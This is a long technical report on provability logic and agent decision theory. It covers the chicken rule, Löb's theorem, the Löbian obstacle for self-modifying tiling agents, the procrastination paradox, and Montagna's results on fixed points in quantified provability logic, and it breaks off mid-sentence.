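This version doesn't need a chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem, if the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof that one-boxing pays at least 1,000,000. The action it takes therefore has a proven lower bound of at least 1,000,000 on its payoff, and this bound is true because PA proves only truths. Only one-boxing can pay that much, so the agent one-boxes. The weakness of this version is that its time limit has to be long enough for the problem.

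A commenter suggested narrowing an interval around each payoff until the intervals no longer overlap. This can fail without a chicken rule, because an early proof that the agent doesn't one-box would also show that one-boxing pays exactly 0, and the agent would settle for 1,000.

### Why the chicken rule is hard to avoid

Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best payoff for a certain class of agents. These agents have finitely many actions but can have infinitely many possible payoffs. For each action, the agent tests the payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. The theorem assumes that the payoff depends only on the action and that PA proves the true payoff claim for every action. The second assumption ensures that every search ends.

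The agent can start each search with an imaginary payoff ∞, higher than any number. PA proves that an action pays ∞ only if it proves that the agent doesn't take that action. But the agent would then take it, as under the chicken rule, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves only truths, it never proves that an action pays ∞, and the agent finds the true payoffs.

Now suppose the searches start with ordinary numbers, and let a be the action whose search starts with the lowest number, f. If payoffs higher than f are possible, another action b may have one.

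1. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take a, the agent would record f for a.
2. For b it would record either the true payoff or the first number tested. The true payoff is higher than f, and the first number tested is at least as high (assume that b wins ties).
3. The agent would therefore not take a.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent doesn't take a. This argument doesn't depend on the true payoff of a, so the agent passes up a even if its payoff is a billion. The only safe starting point is a value that no payoff can exceed. An agent with a finite list of payoffs can start from the highest one, but if payoffs have no upper limit, it must start from ∞.

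A later version of the theorem drops the fixed search order. It covers any agent that learns about the universe only by asking which payoff claims are provable and that halts on every consistent set of answers. If such an agent gets the best payoff in every universe that just looks up the action's payoff in a table, it must test each action with the chicken rule and otherwise take the action with the highest provable payoff.

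Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its knowledge of itself and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule can also lead to bad choices outside the class of universes that the theorem covers. Suppose defecting yields 5, and cooperating yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent defects, in which case it yields 0. A program that always cooperates gets 10. We can work out what Nisan's agent does by using the chain of levels from the finite case, where level 0 describes what would happen if PA were inconsistent. The agent defects at level 0. At level 1, it is provable that the agent defects, so the chicken rule makes it cooperate and it gets 0. From level 2 upwards, cooperating has yielded 0 at every lower level where the agent cooperated, so the agent defects. It gets 5, and PA proves that cooperating would have yielded 0.

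### Games between different agents

The assumption that every action has a provable payoff often fails when there are several agents. If another player also uses an oracle, PA can't prove that the oracle won't answer yes to everything, because PA can't prove its own consistency. So PA may not be able to prove what the other player does. The two copies of Nisan's agent avoid this problem only because PA proves that they act alike. Slepnev likewise claimed a solution only for the symmetric game.

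A trivial difference between the players is enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose player 2 is identical to player 1, except that it checks for a proof that it defects before it checks for a proof that it cooperates. The table gives the actions of player 1 and player 2, in that order.

| Level | Identical players | Player 2 checks in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, D | D, C |
| 1 | C, C | C, D |
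| 2 and above | C, C | D, D |

At level 2 in the right-hand column, each player has cooperated at one lower level, which paid −1, and defected at the other, which paid 2. Both therefore defect at level 2 and at every higher level. Each actually gets 0 instead of 1. Neither player has a provable payoff for defecting, because defecting pays 2 at one level and 0 at others.

Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor and Loeb*, describes the general procedure in terms of Löb's theorem. An agent can use the theorem, which is usually read as a limitation, to bring about a good outcome x. If the agent acts so that □x → x is provably true, then PA proves x, and x happens. To choose an action, the agent searches for what follows from assuming it takes each one. It then takes the action with the best provable consequence, which makes the assumption about that action true.

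Demski worries that the results depend heavily on the strength of the players' theories. Someone confident that both PA and PA+1 are sound shouldn't care much which one an agent uses, but the choice can determine whether agents cooperate. For example, if Nisan's agents keep the same four instructions and payoffs, but player 1 searches for proofs in PA and player 2 in PA+1, both defect at level 0. At level 1 only player 1 cooperates, and at level 2 only player 2 does. From level 3 upwards both defect, although two players using PA would cooperate.

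According to Demski, the underlying problem is that this reasoning doesn't carry over well to uncertain beliefs. Löb's theorem makes "PA proves that a proof of x would be reliable" equivalent to "PA proves x". This equivalence fails for probabilities, because an agent can be confident that its estimate of x is accurate and still think x unlikely. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that the failure has the advantage of removing Löb's obstacle to trusting one's own beliefs, but also removes the usual argument for cooperation.

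Demski sees more promise in Payor's lemma, which states that if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem. Since x implies □x → x, PA proves □x → □(□x → x), and the assumption then gives □x → x. PA proves this implication, so it also proves □(□x → x), and the assumption gives x. In PA, the lemma's condition is provable exactly when the condition in Löb's theorem is, so the lemma could only help agents that reason with probabilities. Demski has not yet found a general decision procedure for them.

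## Trusting each future proof and trusting all of them

An agent can check any PA proof that it has in front of it, but it may also want to rely in advance on proofs that it hasn't found yet. The Barcan formula would allow this, and Montagna (1984), in *The Predicate Modal Logic of Provability*, shows that the formula is not a law by using an example about PA's own proofs. Let Prf(x, φ) be the arithmetical formula for "x codes a PA proof of φ", so that □φ is short for ∃x Prf(x, φ). The example is

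Prf(x, φ) → φ,

or "if x codes a proof of φ, then φ". PA proves this for each number x. If PA doesn't prove φ, it can't prove it for all x at once.

### Why the Barcan formula fails

Take a particular number n. A program can check whether n codes a proof of φ, and there are two possible results:

- If n codes a proof of φ, then PA proves φ. It therefore also proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ".
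- If n doesn't code a proof of φ, then PA can carry out the check and prove that it doesn't. The implication follows because its "if" part is false.

PA can repeat this argument with a variable in place of n. If Prf(x, φ) is true, then □φ is true by definition. If it is false, PA proves that it is false, since the check is a finite calculation. PA therefore proves

∀x □(Prf(x, φ) → φ).

Now suppose PA also proves the general statement ∀x(Prf(x, φ) → φ). Since x doesn't occur in φ, this statement is equivalent to ∃x Prf(x, φ) → φ, which is □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ. So if PA doesn't prove φ, it doesn't prove the general statement either. In this case the Barcan formula has a true premise and a false conclusion, and since PA proves only truths, it doesn't prove the formula.

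PA proves the premise of the Barcan formula in this case, so the formula is equivalent to its conclusion, □(□φ → φ). By the Löb axiom, this is equivalent to □φ. If φ is ⊥, the Barcan formula is therefore equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. Adding the formula to PA as an axiom schema would therefore add a false axiom.

In the case of ⊥, PA can prove that 0 doesn't code a proof of a contradiction, that 1 doesn't, and so on for each number. But it has no single proof that covers every number, because that would be a proof of PA's consistency. If there were only finitely many numbers to check, PA could join the separate proofs together.

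### Future proofs of a payoff claim

Let φ be the payoff claim "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is 10". The agent can inspect any particular number, say 5,000, and prove that if 5,000 codes a proof of φ, then φ is true. But to trust all future proofs of φ, it would have to prove "if I ever find a proof of φ, then φ is true", and it can do that only if PA already proves φ.

This does little harm to the agents described so far. They wait until they find a proof and then act on it, so they never have to show in advance that their proofs are reliable. The problem arises when an agent has to decide now whether to leave a choice to a later version of itself or to another program that uses the same theory.

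### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that such agents approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which creates a repeating pattern. The "Löbian obstacle" arises when one tries to build a tiling agent in the obvious way.

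Suppose a parent agent has a goal G and is considering a successor. The successor will take an action b only if it finds a PA proof of "if the successor takes b, then G". We can write C(b) for this claim. The successor also has a default action for when it finds no proof, and we assume that the parent can prove that the default achieves G. The parent wants to prove that the successor will achieve G whatever it does:

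1. By inspecting the successor's program, the parent proves that if the successor takes a non-default action b, then □C(b).
2. The parent needs the general statement ∀b(□C(b) → C(b)).
3. From these, it follows that if the successor takes b, then C(b) is true, and therefore G.

Löb's theorem blocks step 2. Suppose PA proved the statement in that step. By the converse Barcan formula, □∀b C(b) implies ∀b □C(b), and step 2 would then give ∀b C(b). So PA would prove □∀b C(b) → ∀b C(b), and by Löb's theorem it would prove ∀b C(b). The parent can therefore trust the successor's proofs only if every action the successor could take, however foolish, provably achieves the goal, in which case the successor has no need to look for proofs.

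A short list of actions doesn't help. Löb's theorem applies to each claim C(b) separately, because □C(b) already quantifies over all possible proofs. The parent could avoid the problem by finding and checking the successor's proof itself, but it would then be doing the successor's thinking. The workshop report *Vingean Reflection* uses the term "Vingean agent" for an agent that can choose an action without planning everything it will do later. An agent with limited time presumably has to work this way, especially if its successor will be better at finding proofs.

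*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle in a design that compares expected payoffs. The agent has a fallback action and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggestion only if the program also supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. People who trust the theory can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. The agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor of the same design. If it could, Löb's theorem would let it prove that no possible action is worse than the successor's fallback.

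The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that rewriting is better than carrying on as it is. The machine can't prove its successor's theory consistent. It also can't prove that a rewrite would be strictly better, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent and that carrying on would lead it to "prove" that an action is best when it really is.

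### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest response is to give the successor a weaker theory than the parent's. Let T0 be a theory such as PA. For every formula φ(x), T1 adds to T0 the axiom "for every x, if T0 proves φ(x), then φ(x)". T2 adds the same axioms about T1, and so on. These axioms are stronger than those of PA+1 and PA+2, which add only consistency statements. An agent that uses T7 can complete step 2 for a successor that uses T6.

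The drawback is that this trust covers only a limited number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that starts with T7 can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T0. A larger starting number raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Even leaving its program unchanged counts as a rewrite, since the next version would use the same theory as the current one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence in which each theory proves that everything provable in the next theory is true, so the chain of successors never has to end. The theories are consistent, but they prove false statements, and a simple decision problem shows how these could mislead an agent.

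### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or leave its program as it is and face the same choice at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason:

1. If I don't press the button now, my next version will either press it or find a proof that the button will be pressed later anyway.
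2. I trust my next version's proofs.
3. So the button will be pressed in either case, and I don't need to press it now.

Every later version reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

With the infinite sequence, the first agent uses T0, the next uses T1, and so on. Each agent proves that the button will eventually be pressed, because it trusts the next agent's proof that it will. The button is never pressed, but every theory in the sequence can still be consistent, because no finite wait rules out a later press.

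An agent using ordinary PA avoids the paradox because it can't carry out step 2, so it presses the button if that is its fallback. Fallenstein and Soares therefore treat the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox as parts of the same problem, since an agent with too little trust can't approve a harmless successor and one with too much can put off its goal forever.

The paradox doesn't depend on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares note that a system designed by Paul Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same problem. In the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a commenter suggests that agents might avoid endless delay if they gave less weight to later payoffs. The commenter isn't sure we should want this, because it would imply that a good civilization that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as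 good as one that continues indefinitely.

### An endless sequence of true theories

A more limited kind of trust can continue forever without producing false theorems. Christiano and Fallenstein worked out the construction at a workshop in December 2013, and Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, gives the details. Let ψ(n) mean that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory. The theory Tn is PA with one extra axiom:

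ψ(n) → "Tn+1 is consistent".

If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for each particular n by checking that number. Each theory therefore proves that the next one is consistent. But PA can't prove ∀n ψ(n), because that would prove the consistency of ZFC. The construction relies on this gap between proving each instance and proving the universal statement, which is the same gap that Montagna's example shows.

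It isn't obvious that these theories are consistent, since each one refers to the next and the sequence never reaches a bottom. Fallenstein's proof first considers what would happen if ZFC were inconsistent:

1. There would be a smallest n that codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. PA could check this, so the extra axiom of Tn would add nothing, and Tn would be equivalent to PA.
2. The theory before it would be equivalent to PA+1, the one before that to PA+2, and so on back to T0. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
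3. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".
4. If T0 really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

So if ZFC is consistent, T0 is too. The later theories are also consistent, because a contradiction in one would produce a contradiction in the theory before it. Each extra axiom is only the statement that a consistent theory is consistent, so all the theories are true.

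For some goals, the parent only needs to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. Suppose the goal is that the world is not destroyed at any time t, and that a program can check whether it has been destroyed by a given time. If the successor's theory proved that the goal holds when it doesn't, the program would find that the world had been destroyed by some time. The theory could also prove that result, so it would contradict itself. The parent has proved that the theory is consistent, so the parent can trust the successor's proof. The same argument works for any claim that every number has some property that a program can check. It doesn't work for "the button will eventually be pressed", because no check at a particular time can refute that claim.

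Some comparisons of total payoff also have the right form. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that adds up its payoffs over all future times, giving later payoffs less weight so that the total stays finite. To show that one action is at least as good as another, the agent can show that, for every pair of times, the first action's total up to one time, plus the most that could still come later, is at least the second action's total up to the other time. A program can check each comparison when the payoffs and weights are computable rational numbers.

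The agent still has to switch to a weaker theory at every step. But logicians measure the strength of theories with proof-theoretic ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so by this measure the theories eventually stop getting weaker. The agent still can't trust an exact copy of itself.

### A trust parameter that never runs out

Another reply in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper lets every agent in the chain use the same theory. They called it parametric polymorphism, and later writers call it model polymorphism. The theory has a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Roughly, its extra axioms are that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

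Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. It is considering a harmless action that leaves its program unchanged.

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the next version will act only on a proof that nothing will go wrong for κ steps after that.
3. By the trust axiom, the parent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 of those steps.
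4. The current step is harmless, which makes κ steps in total.

The parent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and so can every later version. The theory avoids Löb's theorem because the statement the parent gets back covers one step less than the one the successor proved.

By induction, the axioms are true whichever natural number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they have no effect. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves about κ is true of n, which is what the axioms state when κ is n + 1. The theory therefore can't prove that κ is greater than 0, or that it is smaller than any given number.

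In the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one reader supposed that the chain would end when some agent discovered that κ was too small. The reply was that an agent never discovers anything about κ and can always approve another successor. This ignorance also prevents procrastination. If the agent has to prove that the button will be pressed within κ further steps, it must press the button now rather than leave it to its successor, because κ might be 0.

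This kind of trust covers only some of the agent's goals, and *Vingean Reflection* describes a case in which it isn't enough. An agent facing a difficult decision sees a copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent can prove that the copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, so taking the same action would save time. But the agent trusts the copy's proof for only κ − 1 steps, which is enough for future decisions, while its current decision requires a guarantee for κ steps.

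One commenter thought the agent should refuse to imitate the copy. Otherwise, a reliable predictor could tell the agent that it was about to take some arbitrary action, and the agent would conclude that the action must be safe and take it. The post then added a condition that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation must have a beginning. The condition seems right, since it ensures that someone did the checking.

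Trust in past proofs raises a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent runs out of memory, so it writes a theorem φ in a notebook without the proof. Later it reads the note and concludes that it proved φ. This gives it □φ, but not φ. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should be as willing to act on □φ, □□φ and so on as on φ. This solves the notebook problem, but it doesn't let the agent imitate a copy, because the agent can prove only that the copy had a safety proof with some number of boxes, not what the number is.

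### Proposals since 2024

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) revisits a puzzle by cousin_it. A program may be asked whether it wants some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program as its successor. It should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every chain of successors must also keep accepting the chocolate. Payor has the parent prove that a safety proof will exist (□φ) instead of proving safety (φ) directly, so the parent doesn't need the step from □φ to φ. Someone who believes that PA proves only truths can take that step from outside. Payor describes the result as an agent that trusts a copy of itself to make future decisions, and credits the basic idea to a post written 13 years earlier.

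*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement that agents prove their actions acceptable. It sketches conditions, for several versions of updateless decision theory, under which agents that maximize expected payoff would keep their properties over time. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would approve similar successors.

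*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) proposes a change to the logic of knowledge, where Kφ means that an agent knows φ. Standard versions include the Truth axiom, Kφ → φ, and prove Kφ → KKφ, which means that the agent knows what it knows. Ahrenbach shows that if the agent can form self-referential sentences, these versions lead to Löb's theorem for K and then imply that the agent knows everything, including contradictions.

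Ahrenbach's solution is to drop Kφ → KKφ and keep the Truth axiom, along with the rule that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. If a parent agent's successor acted only on what it knew, the Truth axiom would give the parent the general trust that PA can't provide.

One can test the proposal with the sentence ψ ↔ ¬Kψ, which makes ψ true exactly when the agent does not know ψ. Ahrenbach argues that a logic for humanlike agents should allow such sentences.

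1. Suppose Kψ. The Truth axiom gives ψ, and the equivalence then gives ¬Kψ. This is a contradiction, so the logic proves ¬Kψ.
2. By the equivalence, the logic also proves ψ.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so the logic proves Kψ, which contradicts step 1.

This argument, known as the knower paradox, never uses Kφ → KKφ, so dropping that principle doesn't block it. Ahrenbach describes small models in which Löb's theorem fails, which shows that the modal axioms alone don't imply it. But no model of the Truth axiom can make ψ ↔ ¬Kψ true at every point, so these models exclude the self-referential sentences that the paradox uses.

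Ahrenbach's logic also has an operator for belief, where Bφ means that the agent believes φ. Beliefs don't have to be true, but they have to be consistent, and the agent must believe whatever it knows. A further axiom says that if the agent believes φ, it doesn't also believe that it doesn't know φ. With these axioms, the sentence ψ ↔ ¬Bψ leads to a contradiction as well:

1. Suppose Kψ. The Truth axiom gives ψ, and so ¬Bψ. But the agent believes whatever it knows, which gives Bψ. The logic therefore proves ¬Kψ.
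2. The agent knows this theorem, so it believes that it doesn't know ψ. By the further axiom, it doesn't believe ψ.
3. The logic has now proved ¬Bψ, and therefore ψ. The agent knows every theorem, so the logic proves Kψ, which contradicts step 1.

Ahrenbach also offers a weaker version of the further axiom, in which an agent that believes φ doesn't know that it doesn't know φ. The same argument works against it, because in step 2 the agent knows that it doesn't know ψ.

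## A commitment defined by a quantified statement about itself

An agent may want to settle in advance what it will do in infinitely many circumstances. Suppose it can make a standing commitment, such as always keeping its side of a bargain, and number the circumstances in which this might matter 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B mean that the agent commits, and let P(u, v) mean that the payoff in circumstance u is v. One policy is to commit if and only if, for every circumstance, there is a particular payoff that committing provably secures:

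B ↔ ∀u∃v □(B → P(u, v)).

An agent with this policy gets the payoffs it counted on. If it commits, then for each circumstance u there is a payoff v such that PA proves B → P(u, v). Since PA proves only truths, the payoff in u is v.

B appears on both sides of the equation. If this were a formula of GL, the fixed-point theorem would give an equivalent without self-reference, but Montagna proved in 1984 that this equation has no such solution in QGL. His paper deals only with logic, and this report adds the interpretation of the formula as an agent's policy. Montagna's theorem allows P to be any relation between numbers, whether or not it makes sense as a table of payoffs.

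### One circumstance

With only one circumstance, we can drop u, and the equation becomes

B ↔ ∃v □(B → P(v)).

The solution is ∃v □P(v), so the agent commits exactly when PA proves a specific payoff outright. Call this sentence F. We have to check that F is equivalent to ∃v □(F → P(v)):

1. Suppose F is true. Then PA proves P(v) for some number v, so it also proves the weaker statement F → P(v).
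2. For the other direction, suppose PA proves F → P(v) for some v.
3. □P(v) implies F, because F requires only one provable payoff. PA can therefore chain the two implications together and prove □P(v) → P(v).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P(v), so F is true.

QGL can carry out this whole argument because its Löb axiom also applies to formulas with variables. As with the earlier equation B ↔ □(B → q), the condition "if B" inside the box has no effect. It can still matter indirectly, because P(v) may depend on whether the agent commits.

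### Where the argument breaks

Now put ∀u back in front. The obvious candidate is

F = ∀u∃v □P(u, v),

but step 3 no longer works. A provable payoff in one circumstance doesn't imply F, which requires a provable payoff in every circumstance.

If there are only finitely many circumstances, a longer argument repairs the gap. Let G be the right-hand side of the equation with F in place of B, so G means that for each circumstance there is a v such that PA proves F → P(u, v). We need to show that G implies F:

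1. Suppose G is true. PA can check each of the finitely many proofs and combine the results, so PA proves G.
2. G and □F together imply F, because PA can combine a proof of F with its proofs of F → P(u, v) to get P(u, v) for each circumstance.
3. PA can carry out step 2 and it proves G, so it proves □F → F. By Löb's theorem, it proves F.
4. By step 2, F is true.

With infinitely many circumstances, only step 1 fails. PA can still prove for each u that the required proof exists, but it may have no single proof that covers every u. Combining the separate proofs into a general one would require an instance of the Barcan formula. If we added that formula to QGL, the argument would work and F would solve the equation. This doesn't help an agent that uses PA, because the Barcan formula is false for some statements about PA. Montagna left open whether adding the formula to QGL would restore the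 fixed-point theorem in general.

### Montagna's model

To rule out every solution, including ones more complicated than the candidate that failed, Montagna built a model with levels 0, 1, 2, …, where a box refers to all lower levels, as in the chain used earlier to compute what agents do. Unlike in that chain, the quantifiers at level n range only over the numbers n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on. The domain therefore shrinks as the level rises, but every number available at one level is also available at all lower levels.

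In this model, P(u, v) means at level n that v comes after u in the usual ordering with n + 1 moved to the end. At level 0 the ordering is 0, 2, 3, 4, …, 1, and at level 1 it is 1, 3, 4, 5, …, 2. Nothing comes after n + 1 at level n, so P(n + 1, v) is false there for every v.

Every theorem of QGL is true at every level. If QGL proved that some sentence B solves the equation, we could therefore work out where B is true:

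- **Level 0.** Every boxed formula is true here, and so is B.
- **Level 1.** B is true at level 0, where P(1, v) is false for every v. No v works for u = 1, so B is false.
- **Level 2.** B is false at level 1, so B → P(u, v) is true there. At level 0, the numbers from 2 upwards are in their usual order, so v = u + 1 works for every u. B is true.

At each level n above 0, the only possible obstacle is the circumstance u = n, which has no v at level n − 1. So B is true at level n exactly when it is false at level n − 1, which makes it true at the even levels and false at the odd ones.

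No sentence of QGL can have this pattern, so none solves the equation. For any sentence C, we can translate "C is true at level n" into a statement about n that uses only the order of the natural numbers. A box becomes "for every level below n", ∀u becomes "for every u from n upwards", and P is also definable from the order. But any set of natural numbers definable from order alone either is finite or contains all but finitely many numbers, so the set of even numbers is not definable this way. With addition, we could define the even numbers as those of the form y + y, but the translation never produces addition.

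An individual box in Montagna's model changes from true to false at most once, as in the finite case. But the circumstance that makes B false at one level is no longer in the domain at the next level, so the statement about all circumstances can become true again.

### Better and better approximations

Craig Smoryński found a simpler equation with no solution in QGL:

B ↔ ∀u □(B → P(u)).

We can read P(u) as "circumstance u turns out well". The levels and domains are the same as before. At level n, P(u) is false only for u = n + 1. A solution would again have to be true at exactly the even levels.

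One might try to reach a solution by starting with ⊤, putting it in place of B on the right-hand side, and repeating this with each result:

| Formula | Levels where it is true |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | all |
| F1 = ∀u □(⊤ → P(u)) | 0 |
| F2 = ∀u □(F1 → P(u)) | 0, 2, 3, 4, … |
| F3 = ∀u □(F2 → P(u)) | 0, 2 |
| F4 = ∀u □(F3 → P(u)) | 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, … |

Each substitution makes one more level correct, but the process never ends. In GL, by contrast, one substitution solves the corresponding equation B ↔ □(B → q).

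In *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, Iwata and Kurahashi (2020) show that such approximations always exist. For any equation B ↔ A(B) in which B occurs only inside boxes on the right, and any number n, their algorithm produces a formula that solves the equation assuming PA+n is inconsistent. This corresponds to being right at levels 0 to n. But PA+n is consistent, so we can't determine from any of these formulas whether the agent commits.

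### Laws that QGL misses

Montagna's theorem is about QGL, which doesn't prove every law of quantified provability. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a formula that PA proves to be a solution under every realization but that QGL can't prove to be one. Two later results together show that there is no such formula.

Iwata and Kurahashi make Smoryński's model finite. At level n, all numbers from n + 2 upwards behave alike, so a model with levels 0 to k needs only the numbers up to k + 2. They show that every candidate solution fails in one of these finite models. Kogure and Kurahashi cite a theorem of Sergei Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze that every law is true throughout every finite model of this kind. So no candidate solves Smoryński's equation by law.

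The same is true of Montagna's equation. If it had a solution, we could replace P(u, v) with P(u) throughout, which makes the quantifier over v vacuous, and the result would solve Smoryński's equation.

### Why the proof for GL doesn't carry over

Montagna credits Silvio Valentini with locating the step that fails. Every proof of the fixed-point theorem for GL relied on a substitution lemma. Suppose GL proves that D implies B ↔ C, and take a formula A(p) in which p occurs only inside boxes. By the lemma, GL also proves

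□D → (A(B) ↔ A(C)).

In other words, if D is provable, we can replace B with C inside a box.

With quantifiers, this can go wrong. Let D and B both be P(u), let C be ⊤, and let A(p) be ∀u □p. P(u) certainly implies P(u) ↔ ⊤, so the lemma would give

□P(u) → (∀u □P(u) ↔ ∀u □⊤).

Since ∀u □⊤ is always true, this simplifies to □P(u) → ∀u □P(u). If P(u) means "u is even", the formula is false for u = 2, because PA proves that 2 is even but doesn't prove the same of every number.

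The problem is that u stands for one particular number in D, while A(p) has a quantifier that binds u. Montagna proves that the lemma still holds in QGL if D has no free variable that A(p) binds. This restriction applies to the commitment equation because we want to use a fact about one circumstance to simplify B, which quantifies over all circumstances.

### The policy is still well defined

PA has a sentence that satisfies the commitment equation, even though QGL has no formula that does. Once we choose an arithmetical formula for P, we can write the condition "for every u there is a v such that PA proves the implication from the sentence with code x to P(u, v)". Applying the diagonal lemma to this condition gives the sentence B.

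PA also proves that any two such sentences are equivalent. Let B and C both satisfy the equation, and write A(B) and A(C) for their right-hand sides.

1. If PA proves B ↔ C, it can replace one with the other inside every box. So PA proves □(B ↔ C) → (A(B) ↔ A(C)). The restriction on the substitution lemma causes no difficulty, because B and C have no free variables.
2. B is equivalent to A(B), and C to A(C), so PA proves □(B ↔ C) → (B ↔ C).
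3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B ↔ C.

Montagna proves that solutions are unique for every equation in which the unknown sentence occurs only inside boxes, and the same argument works in QGL whenever solutions exist there. So, as with the propositional agents, the choice doesn't depend on how the policy is programmed.

For some payoffs, that choice is easy to see. Suppose PA proves that, for every u, the payoff in circumstance u is 2u whatever the agent does. By the converse Barcan formula, PA proves that each circumstance has a provable payoff. PA therefore proves the right-hand side of the equation, and so proves that the agent commits. But no single formula built from P with connectives, quantifiers and boxes gives the answer for every choice of P. The agent can't always find the answer by searching either. A halting oracle can determine whether one circumstance has a provable payoff,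 but the policy requires a provable payoff in each of infinitely many circumstances.

An equation can determine B completely even when no formula expresses B. This can't happen in GL, because GL has a property called Craig interpolation. If GL proves A → C, then some formula that contains only letters common to A and C is implied by A and implies C. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), which checks the fixed-point theorem for GL in the proof checker Lean, notes that the theorem follows from interpolation. Iwata (2021), in *Some results on modal logics having arithmetical interpretations*, adds that one can use fixed points to construct interpolants in GL.

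Iwata and Kurahashi use this connection to show that interpolation fails in NQGL, an extension of QGL that Yoshihito Tanaka introduced. NQGL has a rule with infinitely many premises, which lets us infer A if, for every n, A follows from the inconsistency of PA+n. This amounts to checking A at every finite level. Suppose the new letters Q and R both stand for solutions of Smoryński's equation. NQGL proves that solutions are unique, so Q implies R. An interpolant between them could contain only P, the one letter they share, and would be equivalent to both. It would then be an explicit solution, which NQGL doesn't have.

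### Quantified policies that do have explicit solutions

Iwata and Kurahashi also identify a large class of quantified equations that QGL can solve. Σ-formulas are built from boxed formulas using "and", "or" and ∃. Each Σ-formula implies its own provability, because a proof that exists can be found and checked. This implication failed in step 1 of the argument for infinitely many circumstances. An equation has an explicit solution if its right-hand side combines Σ-formulas with formulas that don't contain B, using any propositional connectives.

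Several variations on the commitment policy fall into this class. In the last one, L(u) means that the agent makes a loss in circumstance u.

| The agent commits if and only if | Equation | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| some circumstance has a payoff that committing provably secures | B ↔ ∃u∃v □(B → P(u, v)) | ∃u∃v □P(u, v) |
| one proof shows that committing brings a payoff in every circumstance | B ↔ □(B → ∀u∃v P(u, v)) | □∀u∃v P(u, v) |
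| there is no circumstance in which committing provably brings a loss | B ↔ ¬∃u □(B → L(u)) | ⊥ |

The second policy is the closest to the original. It avoids the difficulty by requiring a single general proof, but an agent that follows it passes up commitments that need a separate proof for each circumstance. The agent doesn't need to know any of the payoffs.

An agent following the third policy never commits, although the policy sounds permissive. If we replace B with ⊥ on the right-hand side, PA proves ⊥ → L(u) for every u. There is then a circumstance in which committing "provably" brings a loss, so the right-hand side is false. This makes ⊥ a solution, and by uniqueness it is the only one. The agent provably doesn't commit, so "if I commit, I make a loss" is true only because its "if" part is false. The explicit solution exposes this flaw, which is hard to see in the original wording.

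This third equation also shows that a universal quantifier isn't always an obstacle. We can write its right-hand side as ∀u ¬□(B → L(u)), with ∀u in front of a negated box. The trouble in the commitment equation comes from putting ∀u in front of a statement that something *is* provable.

Some weaker languages can't express the problem. *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) considers formulas without negation or implication, whose only modal operator is ◇. In these logics, a formula can't imply another that has more nested diamonds. The letter p has no diamonds, so it can't be equivalent to a formula in which p occurs inside one.

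Nobody has described exactly which equations QGL can solve. Montagna asked for a procedure that decides whether a given equation has a solution and finds it if so, or a proof that no such procedure exists. Iwata and Kurahashi ask whether QGL can solve any equation that is outside their class but has the unknown sentence only inside boxes.

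## Why no list of axioms yields every law of quantified provability

QGL combines GL, which proves every propositional law of provability, with predicate logic, which proves every formula that is valid because of its quantifiers and connectives alone. Montagna found that the combination still misses a law and does not match the models logicians use for it.

### A formula that is valid on every suitable frame

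With quantifiers, the trees used for GL become Kripke frames. A Kripke frame has a set of points, a relation that fixes which points are above which, and a non-empty domain of objects for each point. Every object in a point's domain also belongs to the domains of the points above it. At each point, ∀ and ∃ range over that point's domain, and □A is true if A is true at every point above it. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true at every point, however we interpret the predicate letters.

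All theorems of QGL are valid on a frame exactly when "above" is transitive and no sequence of points goes up forever. Call such frames suitable. Montagna considered the formula

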